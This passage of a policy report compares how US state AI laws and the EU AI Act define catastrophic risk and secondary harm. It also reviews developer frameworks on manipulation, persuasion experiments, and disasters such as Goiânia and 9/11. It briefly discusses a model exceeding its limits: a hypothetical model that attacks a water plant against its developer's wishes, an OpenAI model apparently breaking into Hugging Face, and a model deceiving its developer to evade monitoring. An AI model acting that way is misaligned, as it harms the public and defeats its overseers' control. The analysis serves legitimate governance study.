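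New York then replaced this article with one that defines catastrophic risk as California does in all important respects (New York State Senate, 2026). The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in property, the list of conduct and the exclusion of lost equity are the same. The amending bill became law on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. It removes the original wording on damages, and with it whatever breadth the law had on monetary harm. It also removes the "probable consequence" test, which makes the law somewhat broader on causation.

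New York's act includes a provision, absent from SB 53, that preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This would be a natural defence against secondary harm, since a developer could argue that the residents who panicked, or the people who spread the rumour, were responsible for the hospital visits. The provision doesn't guarantee that such an argument would succeed, and it doesn't change the definition of catastrophic risk.

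The defence may not matter much under the act itself, because the act penalises failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow one's own framework, and it creates no right for injured people to sue. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has followed California even more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the same list of conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The version of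 the act that the state Senate passed also excluded lost equity value.

A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly used the broader wording, defining "critical risk" by more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. SB 315 uses the California wording, so it is unclear, as in California, whether mental illness and lost output count.

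### Who could settle the meaning?

From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The department has no duty to consider whether "catastrophic risk" includes the right harms, so the review won't necessarily change which harms count.

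New York's office for the act, within the Department of Financial Services, has more discretion. It can adopt rules to implement the act, and from 2028 its annual reports must include any updates to the law that it recommends. It could therefore explain what counts as a serious injury if it thought reporting would not work otherwise. It probably could not add false reports to the list of conduct by rule, because the list is in the statute.

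From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, including with the duty to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor may have to ask whether a developer excluded lost output from its assessments, and why. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which might show how they interpret the definition of catastrophic risk. The law itself doesn't require them to explain their interpretation.

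### Reporting slow harms

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred.

These deadlines work best for harms that everyone can see immediately. After three days, the water attack would have left 24 people dead or seriously injured and caused $200 million in property damage, too little to count as catastrophic. Estimates of lost output would still be rough, and doctors would have diagnosed few residents with a lasting mental disorder. If such disorders count, the attack might qualify as catastrophic months later, when doctors had diagnosed 27 serious cases. The duty to report would then arise too late for the information to help anyone respond.

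Variant A might be reportable sooner as loss of control. If the model attacked the plant against the wishes of its developer and user, a single bodily injury would be enough. If a criminal deliberately used the model to attack the plant, that category would be harder to apply, because the model was doing what its user wanted. The same 24 casualties could therefore be reportable or not depending on who intended the attack.

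### Why the EU counts more

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophe. Its obligations for the most capable general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of those models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

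This definition can cover all the main kinds of secondary harm. Widespread mental illness is a matter of public health, and a collapse of trust in courts or election offices affects society as a whole. Economic disruption can affect the market, whether or not lost trade counts as "property". A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, mentions negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false content.

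The definition's breadth makes it less precise. It doesn't quantify "significant", so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same risk. It also requires more than local harm. A three-day water stoppage in one city might not have a significant impact on the EU market, but a model that could cause such stoppages in many cities would probably pose a systemic risk.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act, turns this into a procedure. It groups risks by the same concerns: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must consider these types when they look for systemic risks in their models. They must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework leaves out harmful manipulation.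 Under the Code, a developer can therefore find that a model poses a systemic risk because of its effect on people's beliefs, even if no cyberattack or theft has occurred.

Incident reporting works differently. Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is "serious" if any of the following results from it, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
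- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The first item refers to "health", where the American statutes refer to "injury", and doesn't limit it to physical health. In the ordinary sense of the word, a lasting and disabling mental disorder is serious harm to health. The list doesn't include lost output or lost trust, so economic disruption counts only if it comes with a harm that is on the list.

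The infrastructure item may not cover the invented attack. Water returned after three days, so a developer could argue that the disruption was not "irreversible". One could respond that some consequences, such as cancelled operations, can't be undone, but the Act refers to the disruption, not its consequences.

The Code sets the deadlines for an initial report, counting from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

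| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even without proof that its model caused the harm, if it suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which lets it add harms that appear later. However, mental illness and lost trust can continue after the incident officially ends.

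### The two variants in law

The results differ most for variant B. The table assumes that the attack happened in a place where the law in question applied.

| | Variant A: the model attacks the plant and writes the false reports | Variant B: the model only writes the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic under SB 53, RAISE or SB 315? | Only if at least 27 mental disorders count as serious injuries, or more than $800 million of lost output counts as lost property | No, because writing false reports is not listed conduct |
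| Reportable in those states? | If it is catastrophic, or if the model was out of control | No, on a plain reading |
| Type of risk under the EU Code | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation, if the reports could distort beliefs on a large scale |
| Serious incident in the EU? | Yes, because four people died | Yes, if the reports led even indirectly to one death or one case of serious harm to health |

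In variant B the stopped water, not the reports, caused the four deaths, so they don't settle the matter in the EU. The 2,000 lasting mental disorders might settle it. Some of those residents would have become ill anyway, because the water really did stop, but the developer would only need to suspect that the reports had seriously harmed one of them. Finding that person would be difficult. A developer can often tell that someone used its model to write a false report, but it has no access to the readers' medical records and may never learn that anyone was hurt.

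Under EU law, a false report counts as a serious incident only if serious harm follows. Because the EU's threshold is low, the amount of harm matters much less than under the American laws, and evidence of a causal link matters more.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 applies to unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of such a model. A break-in by a model acting without meaningful human oversight is a cyberattack, which is among the types of conduct the law lists. But it would count as a realized catastrophic risk only if it led to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property losses.

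Below that level, SB 53 requires reports in fewer cases than its July 2025 version would have. If the model was out of its developer's control, the July version would have required a report for any damage to rights in money or property, and Hugging Face's costs might have been enough. The enacted version requires a report in that case only for death or bodily injury. The only other ground for a report would be that the model deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but that exclusion might not apply here because a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily a test of deception.

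A public records request won't show whether OpenAI or California treated the break-in as reportable, because California's public records law exempts incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary every year from 2027, but it must be anonymized. Officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and OpenAI is free to disclose its own. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, so they required no report.

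The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match because it applies even if no one was hurt. But the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's wording doesn't make clear whether that exception covers a test that was supposed to stay isolated but reached a real company.

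## Why is manipulation in some frameworks and not in others?

Google has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess the risk. OpenAI tracked persuasion, a broader version of the same risk, from 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI included manipulation in a different document, without a threshold.

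Whether a framework covers manipulation matters for secondary harm because a persuasive message usually causes harm through what people do after reading it, such as withdrawing their savings or crowding into an emergency department. A developer with no category for manipulation has no obvious place to assess variant B of the water attack, in which the model only wrote the false reports.

### OpenAI's scale of persuasion

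OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded a model by the kind of human persuasion the model could make easy to produce. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model can produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no effort.

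| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effect, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help for scammers, biased journalists and election campaigns, as if they had hired a large and very cheap workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
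| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if every risk was rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model if any risk was still critical. Its persuasion category also covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over information or access).

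Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models were already rated medium risk for persuasion when the company dropped the category. A rating one level higher would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered the risk. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid this limit, because it kept release limits for biology and cybersecurity.

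### Were OpenAI's reasons good ones?

OpenAI's definition of a severe outcome barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions. In 2023 it meant hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to "many individuals". In 2025 "many" became "thousands". The bigger change was a new list of five criteria, which OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet.

Persuasion probably didn't fail on severity alone. A model that worked as a weapon for controlling states could easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may have come to think such a model was implausible, but it didn't make that argument.

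A more convincing argument would have been that nobody could measure the risk. The 2023 scale depended on comparisons that were very hard to test, especially at the higher levels, where a tester would have had to find out whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

But a lack of good tests doesn't justify dropping persuasion. In the same version, OpenAI created "Research Categories" for capabilities that didn't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because it couldn't fully study them outside classified settings. It also included some kinds of model autonomy because its account of how they might cause harm wasn't mature enough. Persuasion would have fitted well in this group. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but outside the framework.

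Parts of the old category survived under other names. The research category on long-range autonomy now covers a model's ability to carry out a successful social engineering attack, and the one on undermining safeguards covers its ability to deceive the systems that oversee it. So OpenAI still looks for a model that could trick an employee during a cyberattack, but the framework has no category for a model that could convince large numbers of people of something false.

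OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This has some merit, because a propagandist whom OpenAI turns away can go to another developer, and labels showing where content came from are much less useful if few companies adopt them. But OpenAI still tracks biological and cybersecurity capabilities, whose risks also need help from society. Its listed responses include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness at the Critical level in biology, and contributing to better cyberdefence policies at the High level in cybersecurity.

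The remaining argument was that OpenAI's other policies already cover persuasion. Investigators may well be better than laboratory testers at catching a real influence campaign. But these policies only restrict how people use a model and don't limit how persuasive it can become.

Overall, OpenAI had a fair case for abandoning its old scale and a weak one for putting nothing in its place.

### Google's threshold

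*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It presented the threshold as building on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in particular high-stakes contexts. The change must happen through interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't require the harm from a tracked risk to be immediate or irremediable, which helps explain why it could include manipulation.

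For a model at this threshold, Google recommends "Security level 2+", which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model's weights. Measures might include background checks and simulated attacks. Google doesn't recommend stronger security because it expects the harm to be slow and thinks society can defend itself.

The result isn't unusually lenient, however. Google recommends the same security level for its critical thresholds in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though for different reasons. It recommends a higher level only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

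Slow harm is a good reason for lighter security only if someone notices the harm in time to act. The people behind a covert campaign will try to avoid being noticed, and Google can't recall a stolen model. Google doesn't specify which social defences it has in mind. Fact-checkers and public warnings are obvious candidates, but recent experiments cast doubt on defences that rely on readers spotting false claims.

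Besides taking security precautions, Google has to prepare a safety case before releasing a model that has reached the threshold. A safety case is a detailed argument that the model's safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### OpenAI's partial return

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, including those of California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. SB 53 doesn't list manipulation as qualifying conduct, so the Code is almost certainly why the category returned.

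OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the risk of "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike Google's threshold, this covers victims who don't talk to the model. Variant B would fit this description if the person spreading the false reports was running a coordinated campaign.

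OpenAI defines three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none for manipulation. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other categories, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it reviews the tiers for each category. Because manipulation has no tiers, there is no defined level at which its risk would become unacceptable.

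The document's description of severe harm doesn't suit manipulation well either. OpenAI uses SB 53's figures for deaths and property losses. The word "including" before those figures leaves room for other harms, but OpenAI doesn't explain how bad an election interference campaign would have to be to count.

OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. The case for this is quite strong when it comes to influence operations. A pre-release test can show that a model writes persuasively, but honest charities and speechwriters want that too. An influence operation is easier to recognise from the pattern of use, such as dozens of accounts requesting variations on the same false story.

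But monitoring works only while OpenAI runs the model, so it wouldn't help if someone stole the weights. OpenAI can see the text a user requests but often can't see where the user posts it or how readers react. Monitoring also catches misuse only after it has begun. That may be tolerable if the harm builds up over months, but a rumour about poisoned water can send crowds to hospital in an afternoon.

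### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google has tried to test for manipulation before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. It defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. It separates the harm of being manipulated from the harm of what the person then believes or does. A severity threshold written in deaths or dollars can count only the second harm.

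Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they were judging a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it tried to move them in a particular direction. The researchers kept this goal hidden in all the conversations, but told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of them and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other half.

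Participants then gave a new rating and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition, giving up part of their bonus for a cause or investing an extra dollar. The researchers had invented the causes, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

| Topic | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on choices, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
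| Public policy | The model strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, but there was no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | The model strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people invested their bonus, but there was no significant difference in requests for financial advice |
| Health | With manipulative instructions, the model reversed more beliefs. Without them, it strengthened fewer | No significant difference |

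On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't, but it was about equally good at changing people's minds in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change and attacks on other groups with more, although Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. A developer therefore can't estimate how much a model will change people's minds just by counting its manipulative tactics.

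Results from one place or topic also didn't reliably predict results in others. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference, and success in finance didn't predict success in health. A company that took its threshold seriously would have to repeat the test in each setting it was concerned about.

Some of the measured effect may not be manipulation. The researchers suggest that, in finance, a conversation may have helped people engage with technical details better than cards did. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from this kind of help. They also didn't test the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns, so we can learn little about variant B from the experiment. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour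 in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### AI against expert persuaders

A static card is a weak comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with skilled persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

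In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for around 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of people moved participants' ratings compared with the control, and how much further the AI moved them.

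| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

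The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit, compared with about 12 with it. The number of claims correlated with persuasion whether or not the claims were true, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

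This weakens any social defence that depends on readers checking claims for themselves. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

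In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

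The fading gives OpenAI some support, because harm that mostly wears off within a year is harder to call irremediable. But a bank run or an election can be over in days, so a belief doesn't have to last long to do damage. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people may talk to an AI many times, and they say future studies should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

These models have clearly passed the part of the medium level on OpenAI's 2023 scale that refers to a conversation with an ordinary person. The results don't show whether they have reached the high level, because that level refers to a country-wide change agent, which is not the same as a champion debater.

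### From a changed mind to severe harm

The two teams measured attitudes, choices and donations. Choices and donations are closer to real behaviour than attitudes, but none of the three is a severe harm. Supporting a different transport policy doesn't injure anyone, and a donation to Save the Children does some good. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they could not ethically cause real harm to participants, so they looked for small effects that might indicate a larger risk.

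Small effects don't scale up easily. If an AI had the same conversation with a billion people and raised an extra 21.3 pence from each, the total would be £213 million, hundreds of times below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A fraudster would ask for far more than a pound, but people guard their savings more carefully than a study bonus, so an experiment with a small gift can't be used to predict the success rate of a large fraud.

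An AI also has to reach people before it can persuade them. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness. A mildly persuasive rumour that everyone reads could easily do more damage than a highly persuasive conversation that few people start.

It is also unclear what to compare the AI with. If an AI replaces a human campaigner, its marginal contribution is how much its effect exceeds the campaigner's, which was 4.6 to 8.2 points right after the conversation and 1.5 points months later. But an AI is cheap enough to hold conversations that nobody would have paid a person to hold, and in those its whole effect would be additional.

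The biggest gap in the evidence is between people's beliefs and the losses that result from them. Suppose a million residents saw the false reports in variant B, and the reports caused all 30,000 hospital visits by people who hadn't been exposed to anything. That is 3% of readers. If reports written by a person would have led 2% to visit a hospital, the model's marginal contribution is 10,000 visits. Google would need estimates like these to decide whether the additional harm was severe, and neither experiment provides them.

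## How large are secondary harms compared with direct ones?

Evidence on how much harm people's reactions cause comes from real and simulated disasters. In several well-studied cases, the secondary harm was larger than the direct harm, sometimes by a very wide margin. But the margin depends heavily on what the researchers compared, and some reactions people expect after a disaster rarely happen.

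### Goiânia: 112,000 people screened

In 1987, many people in Goiânia, Brazil, handled a small capsule of highly radioactive caesium chloride. In *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. The clean-up required demolishing seven homes and various other buildings.

According to the IAEA, a monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 people over two months. About 250 of them had been contaminated.

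| Direct harm | Number of people | People screened for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 28,000 |
| Radiation burns | 28 | 4,000 |
| Contamination | About 250 | About 450 |

All three ratios describe the same accident, but the largest is about sixty times the smallest. The last ratio is the most useful for estimating how many unharmed people will seek help, because it compares everyone who came with everyone who had a physical reason to come.

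Even so, most of the 112,000 people screened probably weren't psychosocial casualties. Nobody can see or smell radiation, so getting checked was sensible, and a healthy person who queued for an hour and went home relieved suffered very little. The number screened doesn't show how many had stress symptoms, or how many came only because officials advised it. It is better evidence of the demand a frightening event can place on a health system than of mental illness.

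Even if none of the four people who died were among the 28 with burns, the accident killed or seriously injured only about 32 people by this count. SB 53 requires more than 50. A similar accident caused by an AI model through conduct the law covers would meet the casualty threshold only if at least 19 more people counted as seriously injured, for example because they developed a disabling mental disorder.

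### Chernobyl: a ranking without a count

The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies, the World Bank and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reviewed the 1986 nuclear accident in *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005). According to the announcement reproduced in Scoop's *Chernobyl*, by mid-2005 scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the accident, almost all among highly exposed rescue workers, but radiation could eventually kill more people.

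WHO's *Chernobyl* reports that the Chernobyl Forum called the accident's effect on mental health "the largest public health problem created by the accident". The Forum also found "paralyzing fatalism" among residents of affected areas, which it attributed to myths and misperceptions about radiation.

The Forum's statement ranks the problems without giving a number of people made ill, so nobody can use it to calculate a ratio of secondary to direct harm. People often take it as proof that secondary harm can exceed direct harm, which may well be true. Samet and Patel (2013), in *Selected Health Consequences of the Chernobyl Disaster*, point out that the WHO and IAEA reports themselves noted a lack of evidence on psychological effects. Many residents also lived through evacuation and then the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it is hard to know how much of their distress came from fear of radiation.

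### Jaguar Land Rover: lost output without panic

Secondary harm can occur without fear. In late August 2025, a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) halted production at its UK factories for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

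The centre's total includes business interruption at the victim and its suppliers, incident response, and rebuilding IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Lost manufacturing output made up the vast majority of the £1.9 billion. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reported that JLR itself would bear more than half of the total.

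The estimate depends on when production recovered. In October 2025, people didn't expect a full recovery until January 2026, but JLR later said that production had returned to normal by mid-November, according to The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact*. The true cost may therefore be somewhat lower, although Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* mentions a possible upper figure of £5 billion. JLR's accounts don't isolate the cost of the attack, because the company also blamed its losses on US tariffs, the winding down of old Jaguar models and a weaker Chinese market.

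A count of deaths and destroyed property would leave out nearly all of this £1.9 billion loss (about $2.5 billion at the time). If an AI model had carried out the attack on its own, the loss would pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold if lost output counted as lost property, and would probably fall far short if it didn't. It would take about 80 such attacks to reach the lower end of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

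### September 2001: the cost of not flying

The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused enormous direct harm, and researchers have also tried to measure how much the fear that followed cost the American economy. *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) breaks down one such estimate, made by a team Rose led. Its table of losses uses "direct" for business lost at the firms first affected and "indirect" for losses that spread from those firms to the rest of the economy.

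| Cause of lost GDP | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Closure and relocation of firms near the World Trade Center | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| Almost two years of reduced air travel and tourism | $50 billion | $60 billion |

Reduced travel accounts for about 81% of the total. But the four figures add up to $136 billion, while the same paper elsewhere gives the team's total as $109 billion. *The Economic Impacts of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (Rose, Oladosu and colleagues, 2009) puts the total at slightly over $100 billion. The share is therefore safer to use than the individual dollar amounts.

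The team subtracted the decline that had begun before the attacks from the total fall in air travel and attributed the rest to fear. This probably overstates the role of fear. According to a summary by the airline trade association IATA, a study by Ito and Lee found a large temporary fall in travel and a lasting reduction that it linked to the attacks and the tighter security that followed. A passenger who stopped flying because of airport queues was reacting to the government's response, and better communication about the risk of hijacking wouldn't have changed their mind.

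Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the direct harm at $36.5 billion, made up of $26.8 billion in destroyed physical capital and $9.7 billion in lost lifetime earnings, according to USC's *Study Finds Economic Impacts of 9/11 Attacks Less Than Previously Estimated* (2009). Rose's total of $109 billion is three times that. The lowest main estimate, about $35 billion, is roughly equal to the direct harm and comes from *Macroeconomic and Industry Impacts of 9/11* (Werling and Horst, 2009), which counted the net effect over six years. Another team's estimate ranged from zero to $549 billion, depending on whether it attributed none or all of the national recession to the attacks.

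Even these ratios compare unlike things, because a destroyed office is a loss of wealth and lost GDP is a loss of income. Part of an office's value is the income it would have earned, so adding the two together counts some of the loss twice.

*Perceived coping & concern predict terrorism preparedness in Australia* cites an estimate that 1,500 more people than usual died on American roads in the year after the September 11 attacks as travellers drove instead of flying. That is about half the number who died in the attacks. Fear was probably only part of the reason people drove more. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that the change in driving varied widely across regions and wasn't confined to the states nearest the attacks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11*. They suggested that it also depended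 on how easily people could drive.

The ratio is much larger if it includes the cost of government responses. Rose and Blomberg cite economist William Nordhaus's estimate that a war in Iraq would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, but they take no position on whether the war was mainly a reaction to the attacks. Including the higher figure would raise the ratio from three to more than 50.

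### How an economic model separates fear from destruction

A simulation can separate direct from secondary harms more cleanly than any real event does. In a working paper, *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*, Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2010) simulated a "dirty bomb", an explosive mixed with radioactive material, in the financial district of Los Angeles. They adapted a US Department of Homeland Security planning scenario with 180 deaths and 270 serious injuries. They also assumed 20,000 minor injuries and a 30-day closure of one postal district, which produces about 2% of the county's output.

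The researchers used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for how firms, households, investors and governments respond to prices. It covered 436 industries in Los Angeles County. They start from the economy as it is, change one thing, such as the number of workers, and solve for the new prices and quantities at which supply matches demand. The difference from the original economy is the effect of that change.

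They could therefore impose the physical losses and the fear separately. For the physical losses, they removed the labour of the dead and injured and 30 days of the district's output. For the fear, they left workers and buildings alone and changed what people would accept:

- Investors required a gross return of about 14.4% on capital in the district, up from 12%.
- Customers outside the county would pay 25% less for certain goods and services, such as food and tourism.
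- Workers in the district wanted 0.25% more pay.

The table shows the resulting loss of GDP in Los Angeles County.

| Cause | Year of the attack | A typical later year |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day closure | $1,870 million | None |
| Deaths and injuries | $27 million | None |
| Investors' fear | $22 million | $2,941 million |
| Customers' fear | $6 million | $66 million |
| Workers' fear | $7 million | $41 million |

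Fear has little effect in the first year because the researchers hold the county's population, buildings and equipment almost fixed. Over five to ten years, investors can put their money elsewhere and workers can leave.

Giesecke and colleagues assumed that the annual loss from fear rises in a straight line from $35 million in the year of the attack to $3.05 billion five years later, then falls to zero by the tenth year. Under that assumption, the total loss from fear is $15.35 billion, or 8.09 times the $1.9 billion lost to the closure, deaths and injuries. The researchers say a full analysis would need a model that follows the economy over time.

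### What drives the ratio

Investors account for 96% of the loss in a typical later year, so the ratio depends mostly on how much extra return they demand. Giesecke and colleagues inferred this from studies of property prices near other hazards, which found falls of 0% to 36%. They chose 15%, close to the fall in house prices after an unexplained cluster of childhood leukaemia. The next table shows roughly what other choices would have produced, assuming the loss from investors' fear grows in proportion to the fall in prices.

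| Fall in property values | Where the figure comes from | Loss from fear, as a multiple of other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A study of hazardous waste clean-ups, which couldn't rule out no effect | 0.3 |
| 4.7% | The top of that study's range | 2.7 |
| 15% | The leukaemia cluster | 8.1 |
| 36% | Commercial property near urban hazardous waste | 19 |

The ratio also depends on how the deaths are valued. Because the researchers measured GDP, they counted each death as roughly a year of lost wages, or about $42,000, and the 180 deaths came to only $7.5 million. That is reasonable in a study of output but a poor guide to severity. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the deaths would cost $1.8 billion and the ratio would fall from eight to about four.

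The ratio also depends on whether the closure counts as direct or secondary harm. Giesecke and colleagues counted it with the physical losses. But if all lost output is economic disruption, and therefore secondary, the only direct harm left is the $27 million from deaths and injuries, and the ratio rises to about 640. If each death is valued at $10 million, the ratio falls to about nine.

The published version of the study, *Assessment of the regional economic impacts of catastrophic events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2012), replaced some of these assumptions with survey results. According to CREATE, the terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California where some of the researchers worked, they showed 625 Americans a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack. Of the respondents, 41% said that after six months they still wouldn't consider shopping or dining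 in the district. On average, respondents wanted 25% more pay to go back to work there, a hundred times the figure in the working paper.

The survey was an improvement, but respondents described what they would do in a situation they had never faced, and they risked nothing by asking for a large raise. People may well return to work for less when they have rent to pay.

The published study is usually quoted for its finding that behavioural losses from fear are 15 times the immediate damage. That ratio is nearly twice the working paper's because the estimated immediate loss fell from $1.9 billion to just over $1 billion, while the estimated loss from fear stayed at about $15 billion.

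### Reactions that don't appear

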